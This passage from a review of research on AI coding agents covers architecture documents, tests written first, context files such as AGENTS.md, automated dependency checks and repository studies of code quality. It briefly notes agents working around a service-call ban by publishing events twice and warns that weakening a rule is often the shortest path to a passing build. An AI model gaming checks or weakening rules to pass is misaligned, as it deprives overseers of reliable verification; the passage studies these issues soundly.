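In *Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents*, Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2026) tested a workflow in which a model, overseen by a person, turns requirements and an architecture document into an implementation plan and then writes the code. In three experiments with one agent, the architecture document made the code follow the intended design substantially more closely. Adding the plan further improved modularity and functional correctness.

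This is a small workshop study that tested whether one main use case worked, and human oversight may have prevented some mistakes. But the effect of the plan is worth comparing with the losses in *Constraint decay*, where the task gave the rules and features but not how they fit together. An agent that has to write a plan first has a chance to notice, for example, that the comment service has no way to look up who should get the notification.

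Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) were much more pessimistic in *AI-Generated Smells*, concluding that detailed prompting does not prevent bloated and tightly coupled code. They used MetaGPT, a system in which several agents take roles such as architect and engineer, with the model Qwen-Coder 480B. It built each of five applications four times, with a more detailed prompt each time, which gave 20 projects. An analysis tool then counted code smells, which are patterns that often indicate poor design. The level of detail in the prompt made no detectable difference to the number of smells. The number of architectural smells was, however, strongly correlated with the number of lines of code (rank correlation 0.94).

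The extra detail mostly described features, though, not design. The first prompt for one application describes a game in which a character crosses a road, and includes an instruction to use object-oriented programming and "modularize the objects and files". The fourth prompt adds rising difficulty, a menu of levels, coins and character skins, but its design instruction is about the same. This tests whether describing more features improves the architecture, and there is no particular reason to expect that. With only five projects at each level of detail, a moderate effect could also easily have gone unnoticed. The correlation also partly reflects program length, because it uses the total number of smells, not the number per thousand lines, and longer programs tend to have more smells.

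Their other experiment used 90 short programming problems and has a similar weakness. A structured prompt didn't reduce the number of overlong functions, which rose from 11 to 13 for Qwen-Coder 480B. But that prompt required the model to put its core logic inside a single given method, which strongly encourages long functions.

The study is better evidence about general design advice. In preliminary trials without an instruction to modularize, the agents often wrote one monolithic script or put too much into a single class. With the instruction, they split the code into files but scattered related behavior among them, which Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby call a "modular mirage". By Parnas's criterion, each module should hide a decision that is likely to change. An agent told only to modularize has to work out which decisions those are, unless the prompt specifies one, as in "one function decides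 which orders to return".

Most of the disagreement comes from how explicitly the task stated the design. Agents largely followed a design when the task spelled it out, as in the experiments of Canedo, Cervantes and colleagues, and Dente and colleagues. Longer feature lists and a general request for modules didn't produce a design. SlopCodeBench's quality prompt falls in between. It named concrete faults and reduced them at first, but mostly didn't slow the later decline in quality.

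The studies still differ on whether a prescribed architecture harms behavior. Canedo's service kept all its data in memory and used no outside libraries, so the agents didn't have to work with databases, which caused the largest losses in *Constraint decay*. Canedo's measure is also less strict, because it checks that each route has a handler, not that the handler gives the right answers. Sonnet may have had some of the same problems without the route count detecting them.

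### Tests written before the code

The acceptance checks in a specification can also become tests, but the timing matters. Suppose an agent misreads the CSV specification and includes cancelled orders. If it writes its tests while looking at that code, it may well write a test that expects cancelled orders. A test based on the line "a cancelled order never appears in the file" would fail on the same code.

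*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models wrote ten solutions to each task in three collections of Python problems. The study kept only solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, and excluded those that failed more than half of the reference tests. For each task, it then used the solution whose fault was hardest to detect. Tests written from the task description alone caught 25% of these faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't remove the difference.

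Writing tests first therefore improves results with little extra effort, but the tests still missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the selection favored faults that are hard to find. The problems were also small and self-contained, with fairly complete descriptions. When a specification has gaps, tests based on it will usually have the same gaps. If nobody mentions company accounts, for example, the agent probably won't test them, whether it writes the tests or the code first.

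Tests like these also wouldn't check how the CSV export is structured unless the specification included a rule like the one about imports in the handlers folder.

### The missing controlled trial

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of spec-driven development as a whole. Agarwal and colleagues found only limited evidence for its makers' claims. The largest study they discuss, of 88,052 pull requests, looked for signs such as linked issues and references to design documents, not for the files that spec-driven tools produce. The others include a study of four projects, a study of a course with 14 students, and evaluations of two frameworks by their own creators.

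*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a four-month pilot of Spec Kit with 14 engineers in three teams. The pilot was not meant as a controlled experiment and deliberately left out junior developers. Taghavi and Bhavani ran 128 trials on 32 features, but they compared versions of the Spec Kit workflow only with each other, so their results don't show whether the workflow is better than an ordinary prompt. Adding steps that look up facts in the project and check the intermediate documents raised a judge model's score by 0.15 on a five-point scale.

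A fair trial would also have to count the time spent on documents. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) mentions a study in which an agent's specification went through 14 rounds of refinement before coding and the result went through 17 rounds of verification after. That many rounds would be absurd for a CSV button but might be reasonable for a payment system, depending on how much work each round takes and what problems it turns up.

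The trial should then have other people or agents extend both groups' code. It could also test whether the agent needs to read the specification. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that individual developers may benefit because writing a specification makes them clarify what they want before they delegate. One group of developers could write a full specification, put it away and then prompt the agent as usual. If their code were as good as that of the group whose agents read the specification, most of the benefit would come from writing the specification.

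## Standing instructions and automatic checks in the repository

The CSV specification covers one task. When someone asks for the PDF export a month later, the agent starts a new session without it, so the rule that handlers never query the orders table has to reach the agent again. Teams usually put such rules in a context file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent loads at the start of each session. Part of the shop's file could look like this:

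```text
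## Where things are
- shop/handlers/  one file per web page, no business rules
- shop/orders/    finding and changing orders
- shop/exports/   CSV and other file formats
- shop/database/  the database connection

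## Rules
- Code in shop/handlers/ must not import from shop/database/.
  Use a function in shop/orders/ instead.
- Code in shop/exports/ must not import from shop/database/
  or shop/handlers/.
```

The first part is a map of the folders, which the agent could mostly work out for itself. The second part contains two dependency rules, which restrict what one part of the program may import from another. These are harder to infer because, if no handler currently imports the database code, the agent can't tell whether that is a rule or a coincidence.

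Many context files lack architectural constraints. For *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), Cai, Li and colleagues collected 7,310 rules written for AI coding tools and surveyed 99 practitioners. The practitioners rated architectural constraints as highly important, but the files mostly covered workflow and formatting.

The rules also need to be in a file the agent loads automatically. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study in which agents without a reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

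### Accurate maps and broken rules

An agent treats its context file as true, so errors in the file matter. Ghimire and Damian compared 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects with the projects' code. The context files contained 41,090 path claims, which name a folder or file, and 184 dependency rules that a program could check.

The maps were mostly accurate. The checking program couldn't find 5.3% of the paths, but a manual review of a sample showed that fewer than half of these were real errors. Others were examples or files that the build generates. The estimated error rate is 2.2%, compared with 3.5% for the projects' READMEs. When a path disappeared and made a claim outdated, developers or their agents fixed the claim in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit.

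The rules were less reliable. The code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written. For 26 of those 33, all the offending imports were older than the project's first context file. One rule banned a data-format library from a project's business code, which imported it in 107 places. Another banned a user-interface library that the team was "actively removing", and the number of imports later fell from 132 to 74. Teams seem to have been describing the architecture they wanted, often without mentioning that they didn't have it yet.

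The true share of broken rules is probably higher than 18%. Ghimire and Damian inspected 40 rules that had seemed intact and found that the program had missed a violation in five. If it missed violations at the same rate in all 129 such rules, more than a quarter of the 184 rules would be broken.

Only 14 of the 7,480 commits that changed code covered by a rule added a violation. Five were among the 1,728 agent-assisted commits (0.29%) and nine were among the others (0.16%), a difference that is not statistically significant. Within the same project, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.7 to 10.2. Some agents leave no trace, so the comparison group includes some of their work. Ghimire and Damian estimate that they would need about 54,000 commits to detect a difference of this size reliably.

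### When the code contradicts the rule

An agent gets conflicting guidance when the code contradicts a rule. The context file forbids the library, but the agent finds 107 examples of its use, and agents tend to follow the patterns already in a codebase. The rule may be out of date, apply only to new code, or have exceptions that nobody listed, and a human newcomer would ask a colleague which it is.

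*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which all the existing code contradicted the design the team now wanted. Without guidance, agents adopted the new design in none of 60 trials. They adopted it in 38 of 60 when given an example of it, and in 59 of 60 when given a written rule. In a separate test, agents followed the rule in all 60 trials whether it was in the task description or in the context file.

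So agents can follow a written rule even when all the surrounding code does the opposite. The rules in this experiment explicitly gave the new design priority, which most context files don't do. Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The shop's file could add: "Twelve old handlers still import from shop/database/. Don't copy them."

In the first experiment, 238 of the 240 runs passed the hidden tests, including nearly all the runs that kept the old design, so the tests couldn't have shown which design the agents chose.

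### Effects on success, cost and speed

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured whether context files help agents complete tasks. The study ran four combinations of agent program and model on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no context files, and on 138 new tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written one. Each agent worked both without a context file and with one generated by a model. On the new tasks, it also worked with the developers' own file.

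Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. Both kinds of file raised costs by about a fifth, because the agents ran more tests and searched and read more files.

Agents took about the same number of steps to reach a file that needed changing whether or not they had a folder map. But they did follow instructions. When a context file mentioned the package tool `uv`, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Together with Ghimire and Damian's results, this suggests that folder maps are the more accurate part of a context file but the less useful one, so a team with limited time should spend it on getting the rules right.

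These results provide little evidence about design, because success meant passing tests. Gloaguen and colleagues also replaced the original issues with detailed task descriptions, which left fewer specification gaps for a context file to fill. They suggest limiting context files to instructions that the README lacks, such as unusual conventions and non-functional requirements, which makes dependency rules good candidates.

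*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured speed and token use. Codex recreated 124 small pull requests from ten projects, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without. With the file, the median run took 28.6% less time and produced 16.6% fewer output tokens. This seems to conflict with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Lulla and colleagues included only files that described the project, its architecture and its conventions, and only changes of up to 100 lines. They also checked that 50 of the results were real attempts at the task but didn't otherwise measure correctness, so some of the faster runs may have done less of the work.

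*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared ways of supplying the context, such as loading the whole file or pointing the agent to pages it could look up. Ghimire and Damian list it with Gloaguen and colleagues' study among those that found higher costs and little or no gain in success.

The kind of instruction may matter more than whether the repository has an instruction file. Ghimire and Damian report that *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, found that the most helpful rules were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Dependency rules are also prohibitions.

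### Compliance during a session

Agents may follow a rule at first and then stop. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The context file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 60 to 68% of functions in the main comparisons. The agent never wrote the comment without the instruction.

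McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction around, split the content across several files and added a contradictory instruction in a second file. None of these changes had a detectable effect on compliance. But compliance fell during sessions, with each additional function lowering the odds by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that complies 70% of the time on its first function would comply about 57% of the time on its eleventh.

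That average combines very different results. Compliance fell steeply on one of the three longer tasks and showed no overall downward trend on another. McMillan also noticed the pattern only while analyzing the data, so it needs to be repeated in a new experiment. An instruction to label every function is also unusual because it applies every time the agent writes a function, while a dependency rule applies only when the agent adds an import. Still, a third of functions is a lot to miss for such a simple instruction, and a team that relies on a written rule alone can't tell when the agent has missed it.

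### Code quality in projects with shared instructions

None of these experiments measured whether context files improve a project's code over time. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, looked for such a connection in 509 open-source projects that had adopted coding agents. They grouped the projects by whether the repository contained configuration for AI tools, such as a file of rules. For each group, they estimated how projects changed after their first agent-written pull request, compared with similar projects that hadn't adopted agents.

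The table covers projects in which agents were the first AI coding tool. Cognitive complexity is a measure of branching that penalizes nesting.

| Change after adopting agents | Without AI configuration | With AI configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Code analyzer warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |
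| Lines added per month | +48% | +69% |

Complexity rose half as much in projects with configuration as in projects without it, even though the projects with configuration added more code. Duplication, the main problem in the shop, rose almost equally in both groups.

The configuration may not have caused the difference. Teams that write down their rules may also review more strictly or use better models. The projects with configuration were more popular, with a median of 174 GitHub stars compared with 55 for those without. Some projects may have added the configuration only after adopting agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present the results as hypotheses for further research.

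Chance could also explain the gaps. Assuming the two groups' estimates are independent, the gap in complexity is about 1.3 times its standard error, and the gap in warnings is about 0.8 times. A gap usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant.

### From a written rule to a failed build

A team can enforce a dependency rule much more reliably by having a program check it. The program reads the import statements in each file, identifies which part of the project each one refers to, and checks it against a list of forbidden dependencies. If it finds a violation, the build fails with an error message. The agent receives this message, just as it would for a failed test, and can fix the code before anyone reviews it.

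A simple check for the shop's first rule takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
import ast, pathlib, sys

broken = False
for path in pathlib.Path("shop/handlers").rglob("*.py"):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            names = [a.name for a in node.names]
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            names = [f"{node.module}.{a.name}" for a in node.names]
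        else:
            continue
        if any(f"{n}.".startswith("shop.database.") for n in names):
            print(f"{path}:{node.lineno}: handlers must not import "
                  "shop.database. Use a function in shop/orders/.")
            broken = True
sys.exit(broken)
```

If the original CSV handler gets its `db` object from `shop.database`, it fails this check, and the message gives the agent the file, the line, the rule and an alternative. The CSV specification forbade handlers from importing the database library. The handler would have passed a check based on that wording, because it imports a ready-made connection from another part of the shop instead.

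The short program misses relative imports such as `from ..database import db` and any handler that gets the connection through a third module. Professional tools miss dependencies too. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten such checkers found an average of 77% of the dependencies in test code.

Old code can also make a new check fail immediately. If 107 imports already break a rule, the team can record them as known exceptions and let the build fail only when somebody adds another. The list shrinks as the team fixes the old imports. It also resolves the mixed signals by showing which old code the agent shouldn't copy.

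Many rules can't become checks like this one. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule, but could turn only 176 into checks. Some of the others named parts of the system that didn't correspond to any folder.

### Generated checks in ContextCov

Writing these checks by hand takes time. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a tool that uses language models to generate them from a context file. The tool handles different rules in different ways:

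- It blocks forbidden commands. If the rules ban `npm run compile`, a small program intercepts the command and returns the rule instead.
- It searches the code for forbidden patterns, such as unnecessary parentheses.
- It builds a graph of which modules import which, and looks for forbidden connections and cycles.
- It gives rules that need judgment to a language model, which can warn but not block. One example is a rule in Microsoft's VS Code project that one component must not use another's storage keys.

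Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. The projects had no context files, so a model generated them from existing contributor guides and settings. The agent worked in three conditions: with the context file alone, with comments from a second model that reviewed its patches, or with messages from ContextCov's checks. Each kind of feedback was limited to five rounds.

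| Condition | Patches with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Context file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Context file and model reviewer | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Context file and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The first column favors ContextCov because its own checks determined what counted as a violation, so the agent was correcting its work against the same test that graded it. A team would use the tool the same way. The result shows that agents can act on precise error messages, but not that the checks expressed the rules correctly. When people examined 384 violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code, about 83% were real and the rest were false alarms.

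The 50.3% for the model reviewer is doubtful. For this condition, the paper reports 151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations both from ContextCov's checks and from the reviewer itself. Two such different methods are unlikely to give identical results, so one set of numbers may be a mistake.

The gain in solved tasks is more convincing, since the benchmark's own tests measured it. The agent solved 172 tasks with ContextCov and 159 with the context file alone. The extra rounds probably don't explain the gain, because the agent with the model reviewer also had them and solved only 157. So enforcing rules doesn't necessarily make code work less well. However, these rules came from the projects' existing practices, and the tasks were small bug fixes. Prescribing a whole architecture for a new program, as in *Constraint decay*, is much more demanding.

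ContextCov eliminated every violation of a command or architecture rule that its checks could detect. The remaining violations all involved code patterns. Runs averaged 422 seconds, compared with 328 for the context file alone.

### Maintaining the checks

Some engineers call this kind of work harness engineering, where the harness is everything around the model, including its tools, instructions and checks. In the talk *State of Play*, Böckeler (2026) says that autonomous code generation needs harness engineering and architectural constraints as safety nets.

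One way to build up such a harness is to add a rule after an agent makes a mistake. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), a small team did this in a shared file, and none of the mistakes recurred in the next 11 recorded sessions. The agents followed specific rules more reliably than broad ones, and reviewers said they spent less time on mechanical problems and more on architecture. The team had no comparison group, and 11 sessions may be too few for a rare mistake to recur.

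Automatic checks need maintenance too. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is one developer's record of 118 agent failures, most of them within six weeks. The developer's checks sometimes blocked legitimate work, and one false alarm came back weeks later. Some fixes, including a background process meant to stop agents from editing outdated copies of files, caused new failures.

Sharma suggests that when a rule seems wrong, the agent could propose a correction to the context file. That could improve badly worded rules, but a person should approve the change, because weakening a rule is often the shortest path to a passing build.

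### Checking recorded decisions

Some design decisions are too broad for a check on imports. Many teams document them in architectural decision records, which briefly describe each decision, its context and its consequences. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could detect when code violates such a decision, using 980 records from 109 open-source projects. One model judged whether the code complied, and three others assessed the first model's reasoning.

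The models largely agreed with each other, and the best were over 90% accurate on a sample that experts checked by hand. They did well on decisions that were explicit in the code, but worse on those that depended on how a team deploys the software or on knowledge within the organization. All four were small open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so current frontier models might do better.

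The method probably makes the task look easier than it is. The projects were too large for the models to read whole, so they saw only the five pieces of code that a search found most similar to each decision. The experts judged the answers using the same material. If a handler elsewhere in the project broke the decision, neither the models nor the experts would have seen it. The models could also report violations that didn't exist, because they had instructions to report one if they found no evidence that the team had implemented the decision.

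A model's judgment is therefore better used to raise a warning than to fail a build. It can point a reviewer to a possible problem that no import check would find, but it can't show that the rest of the project is fine.

### Whether the boundary is in the right place

A check can verify that code respects a boundary, but not that the boundary is a good one. Suppose the shop's check rejects the CSV handler. The agent moves the query into a new function, `orders_for_csv()`, in the orders folder, and the build passes. A month later, the agent copies the query into a second function beside it, `orders_for_pdf()`. Both handlers pass the check, but the filter that leaves out cancelled orders is still in two places.

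The team could add a check for duplicated queries, but only after thinking of the problem. No check can determine whether the support staff's export and the customers' export should share a function, or whether their needs differ enough to justify two. That depends on what the shop expects to change, and Parnas thought programmers should choose their modules on the same basis.

Enforcing a badly placed boundary can make a design worse. Canedo's agents sometimes got around the ban on direct calls between services by publishing an event twice. A check on imports would probably have accepted that workaround and rejected the simpler direct call. When agents keep working around the same rule, the team should consider moving the boundary before adding another check.

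## What the records of real projects show

Most of the experiments so far ended when the agent stopped working. Real projects last for years and involve reviewers, old code and people who have to work with the result. Public repositories keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can check whether projects that adopted agents ended up with worse code.

### Finding the agents' work

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) relied on traces of agent use such as instruction files and agents' names on commits, as Robbes and colleagues did. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) also used branch names that begin with `cursor/` or `claude/`, the accounts that opened pull requests, and the phrase "Generated with Claude Code".

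Code completion and code pasted from a chatbot leave no such traces, so some code counted as human is partly AI-written. A trace doesn't prove who wrote the code either. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports an audit of 325 merged pull requests that a public dataset attributes to agents. The agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, and in about a quarter of those, a person had also made substantive changes. In 6.2% of the 325, a person had made all the substantive changes.

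### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Software projects change whether or not they use agents. The usual way to account for this is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a project that adopted an agent with the change in a similar project that didn't. Suppose the adopter had 1,000 code analyzer warnings before adoption and 1,500 six months later, while the other project went from 1,000 to 1,200. The adopter gained 500 warnings and the other project 200, so the estimated effect is 300 extra warnings. The studies below compare percentage changes instead. In this example, warnings grew by a factor of 1.5 in the adopter and 1.2 in the other project, and 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, so the adopter has 25% more warnings than expected.

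The method assumes that both projects would have developed alike without the agent. This assumption fails if, for example, a team adopts an agent because it is about to start a big rewrite. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, but they can check whether the two groups were diverging in the months before adoption. They also match each adopter with projects of similar size and activity. Because projects adopt agents in different months, late adopters can serve as comparisons for early ones until they adopt an agent themselves.

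### Speed, warnings and complexity

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It compared 806 projects that added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that never did. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and then the gain disappeared. Lines added followed the same pattern but rose much more at first.

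Agarwal, He and Vasilescu repeated the analysis for agents that submit whole pull requests. They separated 401 projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent from 117 that had already used an AI code editor. Asterisks in the table mark statistically significant changes.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent, no earlier AI editor | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% | +36%* | +3% |
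| Lines added per month | +29%* | +77%* | −6% |
| Code analyzer warnings | +30%* | +18%* | +19% |
| Cognitive complexity | +42%* | +35%* | +43%* |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | +8% | −1% |

The increase in complexity is the most consistent result, but part of it comes from projects having more code, because complexity is totaled across the whole project. He and colleagues also fitted a model of how a project's size, speed and quality affect each other from month to month. In that model, Cursor still raised complexity by about 9% but had no significant effect on warnings.

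The column for projects with an earlier AI editor needs more caution. Their complexity was already significantly higher than that of the comparison projects two months before the first agent-written pull request, so the agent can't have caused that early difference.

Growing complexity partly explains the vanished speed, according to He and colleagues. They report that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added later by 64.5%, but their published coefficient of −0.718 implies a cut of 39%, because $2^{-0.718} \approx 0.61$. By the same formula, the observed 42% rise in complexity would cut lines added by about 22%. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the model's estimate of Cursor's benefit. The speed may instead have vanished because many developers stopped using Cursor after the first excitement. In months when developers were still editing its configuration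 files, the gain in speed persisted.

### Architectural smells in Java projects

Larsen and Moghaddam looked at the connections between parts of a program, whereas warnings and complexity mostly describe the inside of functions. They used a tool called Arcan to detect architectural smells, which are dependency patterns that tend to make a program harder to change. One is the cyclic dependency. If the shop's orders code imports the exports code to get the column names, and the exports code imports the orders code to get the orders, neither can change safely without the other. Arcan also detects parts that depend on less stable parts, hubs that connect to too many others, and oversized components.

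The study covers 151 open-source Java projects, 74 with visible agent use and 77 without. It uses 1,811 monthly snapshots, up to 13 per project, from six months before adoption to six months after. After adoption, the number of smells was 1.1% higher than expected, with a 95% interval from about −8% to +11%. For a project expected to have 300 smells, that interval runs from about 24 fewer to 33 more.

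So the study rules out a large rise in the number of smells within six months, but not a modest one. Adopters' codebases grew 12.8% more than expected. If the extra code had contained as many smells per line as the old code, the number of smells would also have risen by about 12.8%, which is just outside the interval. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% because the same number of smells was spread over more code, so, as Larsen and Moghaddam stress, the architecture didn't improve.

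Several things weaken the result. Arcan found 333 cyclic dependencies in the average snapshot and fewer than ten of every other type, so the total is nearly a count of cycles, and a rise in the other types could easily go unnoticed. Dependencies on less stable parts did increase by 5.8%, although that could be chance given the number of tests. Arcan also ran out of memory on some of the largest projects, where architecture probably matters most. Finally, the projects were established, with their main structure in place before developers started using the agent.

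The rise in complexity is compatible with the flat number of smells. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside modules while keeping to the boundaries between them, but they haven't tested this. That explanation would fit Ghimire and Damian's finding that agent-assisted commits rarely break a project's written dependency rules.

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) reports even more favorable results. The study examined 50 long-lived Java and Python projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026. By 2026, when all the projects showed traces of agents, they had 7.3% fewer code smells per line than in 2021, and complexity per line hadn't changed significantly. But the study has no comparison group, so five years of ordinary maintenance might have produced the same improvement. Its measures are also per line, so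 adding clean, simple code lowers them.

### Duplication that a detector misses

Duplicated lines did not rise significantly in any of the table's three columns, even though copied code should be the easiest problem for these studies to detect if agents really take the shortest path. Marchezan and colleagues found no significant change either.

One reason may be that SonarQube, the analyzer in these studies, usually counts a block as duplicated only if at least ten statements or 100 tokens in a row are the same. The shop's order query is a single statement, so a project could contain a dozen copies of it without affecting its duplication score.

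*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) instead looked for code that does the same job as other code, even if it looks different. This is closer to the shop's problem, which a reviewer notices only by remembering the other exports. Agents' pull requests contained more of this kind of redundancy than human developers' did, but reviewers responded less negatively to the agents' work.

### How long agent-written code lasts

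Another approach is to track each line of code after it is merged and record when somebody changes or deletes it. GitClear reported that developers were revising a growing share of new code within two weeks and suggested that AI was responsible, though it sells tools for analyzing code changes and so has a commercial interest in such worries. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tested the idea on 215 projects and found little support. Within 14 days of merging, developers or agents had changed 9.6% of the lines written by humans, 8.3% of those written by closely supervised agents such as Copilot, and 12.0% of those written by Devin, an agent that works more independently.

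Such results depend heavily on which lines researchers count. About a third of the human lines in that study were third-party code copied into a project. Updating a copied library changes all its lines at once, so including this code raised the share of human lines that were later modified from 30.1% to 50.3%.

Rahman and colleagues therefore analyzed the same data in 88 ways. Code from supervised agents tended to last somewhat longer than human code. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed Devin's code changing sooner than human code. Only three did when they accounted for the fact that one commit often changes many lines in the same project, and they found about as many such results after shuffling the labels.

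In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) studied why people changed the code in 182 projects. They found no significant difference between agent-written and human-written lines in the overall rate of change, but agent-written lines were fixed at a 49% higher rate (95% interval 5% to 112%). The absolute numbers are small, with bug fixes changing 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines within 180 days. When Rahman and colleagues reran this analysis on their own data, the result depended on how they classified commits as fixes.

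Even a reliable survival rate would be weak evidence of good design. In the shop example, a copy of the query that somebody forgot to update would count as surviving code. Xia and Miller found that agent-written lines were less likely than human-written ones to be restructured later, though the difference wasn't significant. This could mean that the agent-written lines needed less restructuring, or that nobody got around to it.

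### What happens to agents' pull requests

The survival studies include only code that somebody accepted. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made using Claude Code between February and April 2025 to other pull requests by the same developers. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others.

Among merged pull requests, 45.1% of the Claude Code ones were revised before merging, compared with 41.5% of the human ones. The most common revisions to the agent's work were bug fixes (in 47.7% of the revised pull requests), documentation (29.0%), restructuring (27.1%) and style (23.4%). In one case, the agent had repeated the same startup logic in several places, and a reviewer moved it into a shared module. About 12% of all merged Claude Code pull requests had some restructuring before merging.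 The study didn't classify revisions to the human pull requests, so there is no human rate to compare this with. Claude helped with the revisions in 41% of the revised Claude Code pull requests.

Acceptance varies widely between agents. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, give rates for a larger dataset, and read the discussions of 109 rejected pull requests from each group:

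| Author | Pull requests | Accepted | Rejected without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 20,993 | 85.8% | 82.6% |
| Human developers | 6,149 | 82.6% | 62.4% |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 74.6% | 82.6% |
| Claude Code | 380 | 71.3% | 49.5% |
| Devin | 4,673 | 55.5% | 49.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3,891 | 55.0% | 80.7% |

The last column gives the share of rejections with no stated reason. The stated reasons were often unrelated to quality: somebody else had solved the problem, the pull request had become inactive, or it was only an experiment. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found observable technical failures, such as failing tests, in only 35.7% of 353 rejections.

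Reviewers blamed poor design for five of the 545 rejected agent pull requests and six of the 109 rejected human ones. They left two thirds of the agent rejections unexplained, so it is at least as likely that they didn't bother to explain design problems to a machine as that agents design better than people.

A merge also doesn't necessarily mean that a second person approved the design. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which covers performance fixes, the person running the agent also merged its work in 81% of merged cases for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, the median time from opening to merging was 1.23 hours for Claude Code pull requests and about the same for human ones. That is enough time to check a small fix, but hardly enough to debate where a new boundary should go.

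### Why projects may look healthier than benchmark programs

In SlopCodeBench, agents' programs had twice the erosion of 473 human projects, whereas the repository studies found more complexity but no clear architectural damage. The main reason may be dilution. An agent writes every line of a SlopCodeBench program, but only about 7% of commits in the projects Xia and Miller studied carried an agent's name. Even badly designed additions would take a while to show up in a project-wide average. Existing human code also gives the agent a structure to copy.

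People also reject or repair some of the agent's work. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, 30 of them badly designed. If developers reject ten of the bad changes and repair another ten, the project receives 90 changes, of which ten (11%) are bad. A benchmark would have shown 30%. The repository looks better because people spent time on it, and most of that time isn't recorded.

How much this filtering improves design is unclear, because many pull requests are merged so quickly. It does seem to help with bugs. Xia and Miller found that agent-written code changed about 6% faster relative to human code for every additional ten percentage points of a project's pull requests that were merged without review. But projects that skip review may differ in other ways, and the estimate is only just statistically significant.

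Agents also get different work. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), they most often help with documentation, dependency updates and tests. Some of this work, such as correcting a README, involves no architectural decisions.

Smell detectors are too coarse to catch many design problems. The original CSV handler imports the database code, but the database code doesn't import the handler. Copying the handler for the PDF and the support staff's export adds more imports in the same direction, so Arcan could check all three handlers without finding a cyclic dependency.

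Hidden agent use makes the two groups in a comparison more alike. Larsen and Moghaddam found AI traces in 8 of their 90 matched comparison projects, which hardly changes the estimate under their correction formula. But they could count only visible traces. If half of the comparison projects had started using agents without leaving traces, the same formula would double the estimated effect, and the interval for code smells would widen to roughly −16% to +24%.

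### The missing prompts

None of these records shows how complete the agent's instructions were. A repository stores the resulting code but usually not the request that led to it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had the same problem in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, because public reports of agents' failures often omit the user's exact prompt.

Pull request descriptions are a poor substitute for the developer's instructions. In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, Claude Code's descriptions had a median length of 355 words, compared with 56 for the human ones. But the agent writes them after finishing the work, and they describe the decisions it made without showing which ones the developer had asked for. Context files in the repository contain, at best, a project's standing rules.

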